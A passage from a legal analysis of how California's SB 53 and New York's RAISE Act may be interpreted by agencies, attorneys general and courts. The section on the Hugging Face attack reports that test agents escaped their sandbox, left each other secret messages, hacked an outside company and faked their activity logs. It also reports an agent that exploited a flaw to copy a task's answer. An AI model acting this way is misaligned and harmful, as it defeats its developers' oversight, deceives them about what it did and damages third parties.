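DIGIT can also explain the Act without making a rule, with less legal risk than a California agency would face. New York's procedure act exempts interpretive statements that "have no legal effect but are merely explanatory". DIGIT could probably use its website to explain when it thinks a catastrophic risk materializes, without notice and comment. Cal OES would risk issuing an underground regulation if it did the same.

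The exemption ends when an agency treats its guidance as binding. In *Schwartfigure v. Hartnett* (1994), the Court of Appeals considered a Labor Department policy of withholding half of a person's unemployment benefits to recover earlier overpayments. The court held that the policy was a rule because the department applied the same percentage to everyone regardless of their circumstances, and that the department had adopted it without following the required procedure. DIGIT would have the same problem if it automatically rejected filings that departed from its published answers.

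DFS's practice under its cybersecurity regulation, known as Part 500, suggests how DIGIT might use these tools. Since 2017, Part 500 has required banks, insurers and other companies that DFS supervises to protect their computer systems and to report certain incidents within 72 hours. DFS publishes answers to frequently asked questions about the regulation on the same page as its settlements with companies it has penalized, such as Carnival, EyeMed and Robinhood Crypto.

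DFS's treatment of ransomware shows how guidance can turn into law. The original regulation required companies to report any event that was reasonably likely to materially harm their normal operations, but did not mention ransomware. In June 2021, DFS sent companies a letter advising them to report any successful use of ransomware on their internal networks and any intrusion in which a hacker gained access to a privileged account. In November 2022, it proposed adding both to the regulation. After public comments, the final November 2023 version covered ransomware in a material part of a company's systems but left out the separate category for privileged accounts.

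The letter gave companies an answer more than two years before the regulation did, but the regulation kept only half of that answer after notice and comment. A future DIGIT letter on "loss of control" would be good evidence of what the office wants but weaker evidence of what the law will require.

DFS has also used letters to apply Part 500 to AI. In October 2024, it explained how companies should address AI-related threats, such as deepfakes, under the existing regulation, and said the letter imposed no new requirements. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* later reported that DFS had identified the launch of powerful AI models as a development that can require an updated risk assessment. Part 500 requires an update when a change in business or technology materially alters a company's cyber risk, so DFS was giving an example of what "material" means. DIGIT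 could likewise give examples of a "material modification" to a framework.

DFS guidance can look much like a command. *New York sets May deadline for crypto firms to update advertising policies* (2026) reports that in November 2026 DFS told virtual-currency companies it expected them to update their advertising policies by May 10, 2027. A company that depends on DFS for its license has a strong reason to meet such a deadline, whether or not the guidance is legally binding.

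DIGIT would have less leverage over AI developers than DFS has over the companies covered by Part 500. DFS examines those companies, investigates them and negotiates penalties itself. Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT can penalize only failures involving disclosure statements and fees, while the attorney general decides whether to sue over a poor framework or an unreported incident. A developer that rejected DIGIT's guidance on frameworks or incident reporting would want to know whether the attorney general agreed with that guidance.

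A **declaratory ruling** is a more formal option. Under section 204 of the procedure act, anyone may ask an agency how a statute it enforces applies to particular facts. A developer could ask whether halving the frequency of its safety tests would be a material modification. The agency may decline to rule. If it does rule, the ruling binds the agency unless a court sets it aside, and the agency cannot change it retroactively.

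Section 204 covers only statutes "enforceable by" the agency. DIGIT clearly enforces the disclosure requirements, so it could rule on whether a company has to register. It is less clear that DIGIT enforces the framework requirements, because only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking them. Even if DIGIT could rule on those requirements, its ruling would not bind the attorney general, though it would help a developer show that it had acted reasonably.

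### Where things stand

DIGIT is very new. On September 21, 2026, Hochul named Marc Gilman its deputy director and first full-time employee. Gilman previously led compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that DFS staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act, and that more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months.

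The registration portal opened on November 10, and large developers have until January 1, 2027, to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to detail how the state would act against companies that fail to register. Hochul also launched a research center at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. Its researchers could supply technical expertise that DFS lacks, but their view of whether a framework is detailed enough would not bind a developer.

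DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any regulation or published guidance on what the Act's terms mean. Section 1429 does not take effect until January 1. New York bills often authorize agencies to adopt rules before a law's effective date, but the March amendment contains no such provision. DIGIT could still consult on a draft before January 1. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported that lawmakers are considering a second RAISE Act that would give regulators more authority.

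If DIGIT waited for the Act to take effect and published a proposal in the *State Register* on January 6, the comment period would run until at least March 7. It could act sooner through an emergency rule, which normally lasts up to 90 days, but it would have to explain why public safety or welfare required immediate action. Otherwise, developers will have to rely on their own readings of the Act for their first New York incident reports and published frameworks.

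## Do the attorneys general interpret these laws by enforcing them?

An attorney general has to interpret SB 53 or the RAISE Act before suing a developer under it, but nobody else has to accept that interpretation. Both laws give the attorney general **enforcement discretion**, the freedom to choose which suspected violations to pursue and on what legal theory.

Suppose three developers each halve the frequency of their safety tests and do not publish the change. California's attorney general sues the first, settles with the second and takes no action against the third.

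The first developer can argue in court that the change was not "material", and the judge will decide. The second has to do what it agreed to, such as publishing similar changes in future. Its settlement does not bind the other two and may not resolve the legal question, because companies often settle without admitting that they broke the law.

The third developer learns very little. The US Supreme Court explained why in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a federal case about the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. An agency that declines to enforce a law may think nobody has broken it, or it may be short of staff, expect to lose or have more urgent cases. California's attorney general may not even reveal that a case is under consideration, as Fortune found when it asked about the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

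California Attorney General Rob Bonta helped clear OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. In return, the company made security commitments to the state, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. This account comes from Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item summarizing Politico's reporting. The commitments bind OpenAI, but they do not determine what SB 53 requires of Anthropic or Google.

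### Who can ask a court to interpret SB 53

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, so a competitor, customer or advocacy group cannot bring a penalty case to have a court rule on a disputed term. The Midas Project could publicly accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework, but it could not ask a judge to impose a penalty.

Bonta does not appear to have filed any action for penalties under SB 53 as of early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. No such case can arise under the RAISE Act until January.

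Two other kinds of case could lead a California court to interpret SB 53. An employee punished for raising concerns can sue the developer under the whistleblower chapter, and the judge might then have to consider what counts as a catastrophic risk. The ruling could be narrow, because the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation existed. A developer could also ask a court to declare what the law requires of it. Courts generally refuse to answer hypothetical questions, so the developer would need a real dispute with the attorney general, which few companies would want to start.

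### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, began as a test inside OpenAI and gave Bonta an obvious occasion to consider using SB 53.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. It ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only connection to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

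Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. According to Mission Local, a later METR report found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

METR and its research partner did not judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Mission Local reports that they had agreed, at the company's request, to leave that question out.

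OpenAI's investigation found warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It also found that training may have encouraged similar behavior. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead exploited a vulnerability to reach the original and copied the answer. Training rewarded it for completing the task.

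### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). His other two main allegations are that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and obstructed the state's investigation.

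California Attorney General Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI had assured the public it used secure sandboxes and robust monitoring, but learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He says OpenAI has since told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

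California's attorney general wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He is also asking for civil penalties.

The complaint's caption cites two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is "fraudulent" under that law if it is likely to deceive the public. Public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers or obstructs a whole community.

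The word "unlawful" could bring SB 53 into the case. California courts treat a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta could therefore argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 without asking for an SB 53 penalty, and the judge would have to interpret SB 53 to decide whether he was right. But in the complaint's introduction, Bonta accuses OpenAI of violating "California law" without naming SB 53.

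Bonta alleges in the introduction that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which comes close to an SB 53 claim. If those policies were part of OpenAI's frontier AI framework, the failure would be one of the four grounds for an SB 53 penalty. But the introduction does not identify the policies, and Bonta uses the allegation to show that the company's public assurances were misleading. A judge could decide whether they were by comparing what OpenAI told people with what it did, without deciding which document was the framework or what "catastrophic risk" means.

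OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. OpenAI also says it has worked constructively with Bonta's office and shared information. That is hard to reconcile with Bonta's claim that the company stonewalled him, and the court has not yet examined either account.

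### Did SB 53 require OpenAI to report the attack?

If the attack was a critical safety incident, OpenAI had to report it to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. Even if the 15 days ran from the public announcement on July 21, the deadline would have been August 5.

Cal OES thinks no report was due. Jonathan Snow, its deputy director for homeland security, testified at a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The California State Assembly's agenda for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also listed OpenAI and Anthropic as witnesses. A Cal OES spokesperson later said that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

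The public does not know whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The spokesperson did not say which ones. Incident reports are exempt from public records law, so outsiders cannot check. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

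The legal question is less clear-cut than Snow's answer suggests. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena 2026) compares the attack with each of the four kinds of critical safety incident and concludes that coverage is unclear. It sets aside the three categories that require harm because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. This is clearly right for stolen weights and loss of control, which both require death or bodily injury. For a "materialized" catastrophic risk, it depends on how the threshold is read, and Hugging Face's losses might be enough on the any-harm reading.

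The fourth category, deception of the developer, requires no harm but has three other elements:

- **Deceptive techniques.** When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later finding about faked logs makes this element much easier to establish.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** KQED reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena have the better reading. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not deception of the company or an attack on a real business.
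- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest element to satisfy. The attack did little damage compared with the mass harm in the statute, and they note that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its acting alone.

The third element is arguably met, because the statute requires that the deception *demonstrate* a greater risk, and the harm can still lie in the future. The agents also carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the statute's list of dangerous conduct. An attorney general could therefore make a serious case that OpenAI had to report the attack, though OpenAI could cite Snow's testimony in its defense.

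The statutory term "loss of control" may cover very little. OpenAI described 80 losses of control to Bonta, and if none of them injured anyone, none was reportable under that term, though some might still qualify as deception.

### Why Bonta may have chosen other laws

The simplest published explanation for not using SB 53 is that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Constantin (2026) reports this in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, citing Politico, but she was writing three months before Bonta sued.

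OpenAI's conduct fits that view. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents such as breaking into another company's systems. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that the company had lobbied against the original bill. But OpenAI has an interest in saying the law needs extending, because if SB 53 already covered the attack, the company may have owed the state a report.

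Bonta does not appear to have publicly explained his choice. News reports of the filing, including Johnson's, Boone's and Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), quote him on the dangers of OpenAI's testing but not on SB 53. The reasons below are therefore inferences.

Doubt about the incident definitions can explain only part of the choice. It would discourage Bonta from suing over an unreported incident, but SB 53 also penalizes a developer that breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and neither violation requires a critical safety incident. But to prove that OpenAI broke its framework, Bonta would have had to find a firm promise in the right document, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains many qualifications.

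The available remedies probably mattered more. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties, but Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models. A judge can order that under the Unfair Competition Law or public nuisance law.

The Unfair Competition Law can produce large penalties even though its maximum is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, because courts can count a misleading message once for each time it reached someone. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false advertising. The penalty was $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a court counted OpenAI's safety assurances in a similar way, the penalties could be larger under the Unfair Competition Law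 than under SB 53.

Bonta's lawyers also know the older law well. It has decades of case law, and they can prove a deceptive practice under it without showing any link to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. According to Shopifreaks, when Bonta opened the investigation he said he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. His office already enforced these general laws before SB 53.

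This does not mean Bonta thinks OpenAI complied with SB 53. He could ask to amend the complaint or bring a separate penalty case, and his office says it still does not know the full extent of the incidents. But if the lawsuit remains as described in its caption, the court could decide it without defining any disputed term in SB 53.

A lawsuit can also change what a developer does before any court rules. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters the company paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November.

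### Can private groups get around the attorney general?

Four nonprofits filed their own lawsuit in San Francisco on November 12, four days before Bonta's. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, and they want a judge to halt development of the most advanced models.

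The introduction to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also lists incidents since the Hugging Face attack, including one in which an AI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database.

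The caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- releasing models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may lose control of.

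The nonprofits also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance.

SB 53 would not help the nonprofits much, because it does not prohibit any of these five practices. A developer could meet all its duties under SB 53 and still be building a very dangerous model. The nonprofits therefore need another source of law to show that the development itself is unlawful.

A nonprofit might do better if it alleged that a developer had skipped a test its framework required, and asked only for an order to run the test. It could argue that the attorney general's exclusive role covers only SB 53's penalties, which it was not seeking. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar approach in *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), when it let a private group use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge cigarette sales to minors, although the criminal statute on such sales gave the group no right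 to sue.

The developer would reply that lawmakers gave enforcement to the attorney general and did not want private groups to take it over. The nonprofit has the stronger textual argument, because SB 53 restricts who may recover "a civil penalty" but does not mention injunctions.

The nonprofit would also have to show that it had lost money or property, a requirement that voters added to the Unfair Competition Law in 2004. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time and other resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, though the cost of the lawsuit itself does not count. If a court let such a case proceed, it could interpret SB 53 in a suit that the attorney general did not bring.

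District attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law without showing any loss. They might base such a suit on an alleged violation of SB 53, so Bonta may not fully control which questions reach a judge, even though he controls SB 53 penalties.

### New York's two enforcers

New York divides enforcement of the RAISE Act between DIGIT and the attorney general, Letitia James. DIGIT can penalize failures involving disclosure statements and fees. James can sue on the same four grounds as California's attorney general, which include a developer's failure to report an incident or follow its own framework.

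The unit James announced on November 17 is the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. EconoTimes reports that it will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the office, and develop policy proposals. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit, which is still hiring.

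The unit will have to interpret the RAISE Act to do this work. Until DIGIT adopts a regulation that binds James, the two offices could read the same words differently.

For example, DIGIT might publish guidance that adopts the threshold reading of a "materialized" catastrophic risk. A developer whose model helped cause eight deaths might follow that guidance and file no report. James could not make DIGIT withdraw the guidance, but she could still sue on the any-harm reading, and DIGIT could not stop the lawsuit. A court would decide which reading was correct. The developer could cite the guidance as evidence that it had acted reasonably, which might reduce the penalty if it lost.

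The two offices could also disagree about a single company. Suppose DIGIT holds a hearing and decides that a developer is not "large" because it does not control an affiliate whose revenue would bring their combined total above $500 million. James thinks the developer does control the affiliate, and sues the developer for having no framework. The developer would argue that DIGIT had already settled the question.

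That defense might fail. New York courts can treat an agency's decision after a hearing as final, but normally only against someone who took part in the hearing or was closely connected to a participant. In *Juan C. v. Cortines* (1997), a Family Court judge had barred the city's lawyers from using as evidence a gun found on a student. The Court of Appeals held that this ruling did not bind the city's school board in its own disciplinary case, because the board and the lawyers had separate roles. James could similarly argue that her office and DIGIT have separate roles, though a judge might be reluctant to let one part of the state government penalize a company for relying on another.

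The offices have strong reasons to avoid such a conflict. DIGIT receives the incident reports and must consider sending them to James, so her unit will depend on DIGIT for much of its evidence. DIGIT will also need James to represent it in court, as New York's attorney general normally does for state agencies. If a developer challenged a DIGIT regulation that James thought was wrong, her office would ordinarily have to defend it.

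## How much weight would a court give an official's or a developer's reading?

State courts ultimately decide what SB 53 and the RAISE Act mean. They must apply a valid regulation, but the weight they give to any other reading depends on each state's case law.

The federal *Chevron* doctrine does not apply to these state laws. Under *Chevron*, federal courts spent forty years accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous federal statute, until the US Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright* (2024). New York has kept its own version, as Polster and Mann (2025) explain in *New York Court of Appeals Roundup*. A federal judge who needs to know what a state law means must follow the state's highest court, and can sometimes send it the question. The federal appeals court that covers New York did this in an insurance case, *GEICO v. Mayzenberg* (2026). It sent the question in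 November 2024, got an answer a year later and decided the case the following March.

### California: delegated rules and everything else

California's main precedent is *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Bd. of Equalization* (1998), in which the California Supreme Court held that an appeals court had given too much weight to a state agency's reading of the law. Yamaha stored musical instruments in a California warehouse and gave some away as promotional gifts, including to people in other states. The state tax board charged it about $700,000. To justify taxing the out-of-state gifts, the board relied on one sentence it had published in a tax guide, which summarized its lawyers' opinion. The appeals court treated that sentence as settling the question.

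When an agency adopts a regulation using lawmaking power the legislature delegated to it, a judge decides only whether the regulation falls within that power and is reasonably necessary to the law's purpose. Any other agency view is only a legal opinion. The judge interprets the statute independently and gives that opinion as much weight as it deserves.

Courts give an agency's opinion more weight if the subject is technical and the agency knows it well. It also helps if senior officials considered the question carefully, if the public had a chance to comment, and if the agency has held the same view since soon after the law passed. An agency that keeps changing its position gets no deference. The California Supreme Court also drew on an earlier tax case, *Culligan* (1976), in which it refused to treat the board's "litigating position" as a general rule. Justice Stanley Mosk, joined by two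 colleagues, added that courts give no weight to an underground regulation.

The court confirmed this approach in *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Com* (2025). The state's utilities commission had cut the price that power companies pay customers for surplus solar electricity. A lower court upheld the cut under a 1968 test that required courts to accept the commission's reading of a statute if it bore a "reasonable relation" to the statute's text and purpose. The Supreme Court held that this test no longer applied to such cases and called *Yamaha* its leading case. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had argued for more deference to the commission, but the court found none of its arguments persuasive.

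On remand, the California Court of Appeal upheld the price cut again under the stricter test in *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2026). The court treated the new pricing scheme as a delegated regulation because the legislature had told the commission to design one, but it still interpreted the statute itself before deciding that the scheme complied. In its *Petition for Review* (2026), the Environmental Working Group asked the Supreme Court to take the case a second time.

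A court would probably use the same method for the one kind of regulation that SB 53 allows. If Cal OES designated a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to California's, the court would decide for itself what SB 53 requires, including whether a "materialized" risk needs more than 50 casualties. It might then accept the office's reasonable judgment that the federal rule is just as strict.

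### New York: expertise and plain reading

In New York, the weight a court gives a reading depends more on the kind of question. Otto Kurcsics, a motorcyclist hit by a car in 1977, lost $1,400 a month in wages. State insurance law covered lost earnings "up to one thousand dollars per month", less 20%. A regulation by the superintendent of insurance took the 20% off the $1,000 limit, which left $800. Kurcsics argued that the 20% should come off his actual earnings, which would leave $1,120 and entitle him to the full $1,000.

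In *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals ruled for Kurcsics and rejected the insurance superintendent's reading of a statute, even though that reading was in a formal regulation. The court explained that when a question depends on knowledge of how an industry operates or on evaluating facts, courts defer to the agency and uphold any rational reading. But an agency has little special competence in "pure statutory reading and analysis", so its view counts for much less there, and for nothing if it contradicts clear wording. The case is a warning for DIGIT in particular because the superintendent's department later became part of DFS.

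The rule has not changed since. In *Matter of Jun Wang v James* (2023), a prisoner had sued a hospital for malpractice, and the hospital had brought a claim against the pathologist who examined the prisoner's biopsy. The pathologist wanted the state to defend him, which depended on whether he had acted "at the request of" the prison system. Attorney General Letitia James said he had not. Two lower courts deferred to her because she was applying a broad statutory term to specific facts. The Court of Appeals reached the same result as James but interpreted the phrase itself instead of deferring. It noted that it had rarely deferred on the "broad term" ground since *Kurcsics*. James and DIGIT therefore cannot expect deference on "catastrophic risk" simply because the phrase is broad.

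DFS was more successful in *Government Employees Ins. Co. v Mayzenberg* (2025), where the Court of Appeals deferred to its reading of a DFS regulation. The Second Circuit had asked whether the regulation let insurers refuse to pay an acupuncturist who had paid for patient referrals. DFS was not a party, but it filed a brief saying that the rule covered the requirements for getting a license, not later misconduct. The court found this reading rational. A dissenting judge called it an after-the-fact rationalization, but the majority replied that the department had taken the same position in a brief about twenty years earlier.

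DIGIT would therefore gain from writing a regulation before explaining it in an FAQ. A court may give little weight to DIGIT's FAQ answer about a phrase in the RAISE Act, but it should accept the agency's explanation of a phrase in its own regulation if that explanation is rational and fits the regulation's text.

### Who would prevail on "materially contribute"?

Take again the skilled attacker whose work a model cut from two years to two months. Did the model "materially contribute" to the harm?

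A court would first have to decide whether a model "materially contributes" to a harm only when the harm would have been impossible without it, or also when the model made the harm much easier to cause. Judges deal with causation constantly, so no agency has much of an advantage here. A California judge might start with the "substantial factor" test from injury cases, which a contribution can meet if it is more than negligible or theoretical. SB 53 gives some support for such a test, because it excludes harm caused by a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute. Lawmakers evidently expected a model to be one cause among several.

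The court would then have to decide how much the model helped the attacker. That depends on technical evidence about what the attacker could have done without it, and an agency with engineers on its staff might know more about this than a judge.

Suppose DIGIT adopted a regulation under which a model materially contributes if it cuts the time, cost or skill needed for an attack by at least half. The attacker saved 22 of 24 months, or 92%, so the model would qualify. A New York court would probably uphold the rule, because the legislature gave DIGIT power to implement the Act and choosing one half as the threshold is partly a technical judgment. The court would probably reject a rule that counted a saving of 1%, because it would give the word "materially" no effect.

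The readings would probably rank as follows, from most to least weight.

| Reading of "materially contribute" | Likely weight | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| DIGIT regulation | Binds New York courts if valid; persuasive at most in California | A conflict with the Act's text |
| DIGIT FAQ | Some, but little on the purely legal question | Much more if it explains DIGIT's own regulation |
| Attorney general's brief | As much as its arguments deserve | Somewhat more if the office has held the view for years |
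| Cal OES form | Almost none, because a form gives no reasons | None at all if it imposes an underground regulation |
| Developer's framework | None in the developer's favor | A court might use the developer's own words against it |

Whether a court would give more weight to the brief or to the Cal OES form is debatable. Cal OES works with incident reports and is not trying to win a lawsuit, but a brief contains reasoning that a judge can test.

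A developer's framework deserves the least weight because a company cannot define its own legal duties, but it could still matter as evidence. If the framework treated a 30% reduction in an attacker's time as significant, the developer would find it awkward to argue in court that a 92% reduction was insignificant.

Cal OES official Jonathan Snow testified that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A court would give that testimony slightly more weight than it would give a form. Snow is a senior official and spoke within the law's first year, but he gave a conclusion about one incident, without a public comment process. The testimony might help OpenAI more if it argued that it had no warning of any other reading.

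### Broad reading and fair warning

Two principles pull a court in opposite directions when the words are unclear.

SB 53's instruction that courts construe it liberally is law, even though it isn't part of California's codes. The California Supreme Court relied on a similar uncodified passage in the solar case. It also said in *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), a case about lead in faucets, that courts generally read civil laws protecting the public broadly. An attorney general could use both points to argue that a "materialized" risk includes one that caused only minor harm, since early reports help the state respond to danger.

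Even under liberal construction, a court cannot read "more than 50" deaths to include exactly 50. A developer can also quote the law's purposes, because the legislature's findings, in the text reproduced by AGORA, call for "targeted interventions" that balance the technology's benefits against its risks.

An opposing principle, the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, bars the government from punishing people under a rule that gave them no fair notice of what it prohibited or required. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the US Supreme Court set aside sanctions against television networks for brief nudity and swearing because the regulator had tightened its policy after the broadcasts. A developer could make a similar argument if it followed Cal OES's public position on an incident and the attorney general then sought a penalty for failing to report it.

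Companies get less protection from this principle than individuals facing prison. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court said that vagueness matters less in business regulation and where the penalties are civil. One reason was that a business can study the law in advance and may be able to ask an agency what it means. That reason is stronger in New York, where DIGIT can make rules that apply to everyone. California has no office that can give developers a binding general answer, so they have a somewhat better claim that they could not tell what the law required.

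A court could apply different principles when interpreting the obligation and when setting the penalty. For example, it could adopt the broad reading but impose a small penalty on a developer that had reasonably followed the narrow one, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

No court has ruled on whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act is too vague. The closest pending case is a federal lawsuit over another California law, AB 2013, which has required AI developers to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026. In December 2025, xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta, arguing, among other things, that the law never defines "dataset" or "data point" and that its list of required topics is open-ended.

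In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He also held that an open-ended list can still give fair warning. He left some questions for later, such as whether the law covers systems built by third parties, because xAI had not said it ran any.

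The decision was a preliminary one. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that the judge did not find the law constitutional, only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief. He saw a "distinct possibility" that it would eventually win on a separate free speech claim. xAI argued its appeal on November 18, and the appeals court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

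A similar attack on the whole of SB 53 would probably fail too, because developers already use many of its words. OpenAI, for example, uses "material" in its own framework without defining it, which would make it hard for the company to call the word unintelligible.

But "dataset" is an easier case than "single incident" because engineers work with datasets every day. Before 2026, nobody in the industry had to decide whether 40 hospital intrusions were one incident or 40. A developer facing a penalty on such close facts would have a stronger fair-notice argument than one challenging the law in general.

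The case also suggests how a developer could get a ruling before the state enforces the law. Bernal let xAI sue at that stage because the company had complied only partly and the state would not rule out acting against it. A developer whose framework gives little detail might also be able to sue early under SB 53, at least on a constitutional claim.

### Reading an ambiguous framework

Courts will also have to interpret the frameworks themselves, which the developers wrote. When GPT-5.3-Codex was released, OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about whether a sentence in OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards for every model with High hacking ability or only for those that could also act autonomously for long periods.

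Under section 1654 of California's Civil Code, a court that cannot otherwise resolve an uncertainty in a contract reads it against the party that caused the uncertainty. New York courts apply a similar rule to insurance policies. In *Mt. Hawley v. Michelle Kuo*, a January 2026 decision summarized in the New York Appellate Digest, a policy used the phrase "interior tile" without saying whether it included closely related preparatory work. The court adopted the reading that favored coverage.

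The case for treating frameworks the same way is that the developer chose the wording and could have clarified it at any time, while the public had no say. Otherwise a company could benefit from its own poor drafting. The fair-notice principle also helps a developer less here, because a developer is unlikely to be surprised by wording it wrote itself.

On the other side, a framework differs from an insurance contract. An insurance customer has paid for coverage, but the state gave OpenAI nothing in return for its promise, and SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. A developer that loses also faces a penalty, whereas an insurer that loses pays a benefit. And if developers expected to lose every dispute over ambiguous wording, they would have a reason to make fewer specific promises.

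OpenAI might go further and ask a court to defer to its reading because it wrote the framework. New York courts defer to agencies partly because the agency that wrote a regulation "is best positioned" to describe its intent, as a court said in *Matter of Tomei v. McDonald*, quoting an earlier case. But the same passage refers to the agency's "legislatively delegated authority" to interpret the text, which a private company does not have.

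The drafting rule matters less if the attorney general alleges that a company made a misleading statement rather than that it violated its framework. The issue then is how readers would understand the company's words. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy on deception, a seller whose claim has two reasonable meanings is responsible if one of them is false. A state judge could borrow that approach, subject to the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

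No court in either state has decided how to read an ambiguous framework. Since both laws require developers to publish their frameworks, a judge would probably begin with the whole document and ask what an informed member of the public would think the developer had promised. The rule that ambiguity is read against the drafter would then matter only if two readings remained equally plausible, and evidence of past practice could settle the question first. OpenAI explained its "intended meaning" in the system card it published on the day it released the model, which looks like a position adopted for that release. Internal records showing that its staff had already been applying the narrower reading would help it much more.

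## Should an agency have the power to define these terms?

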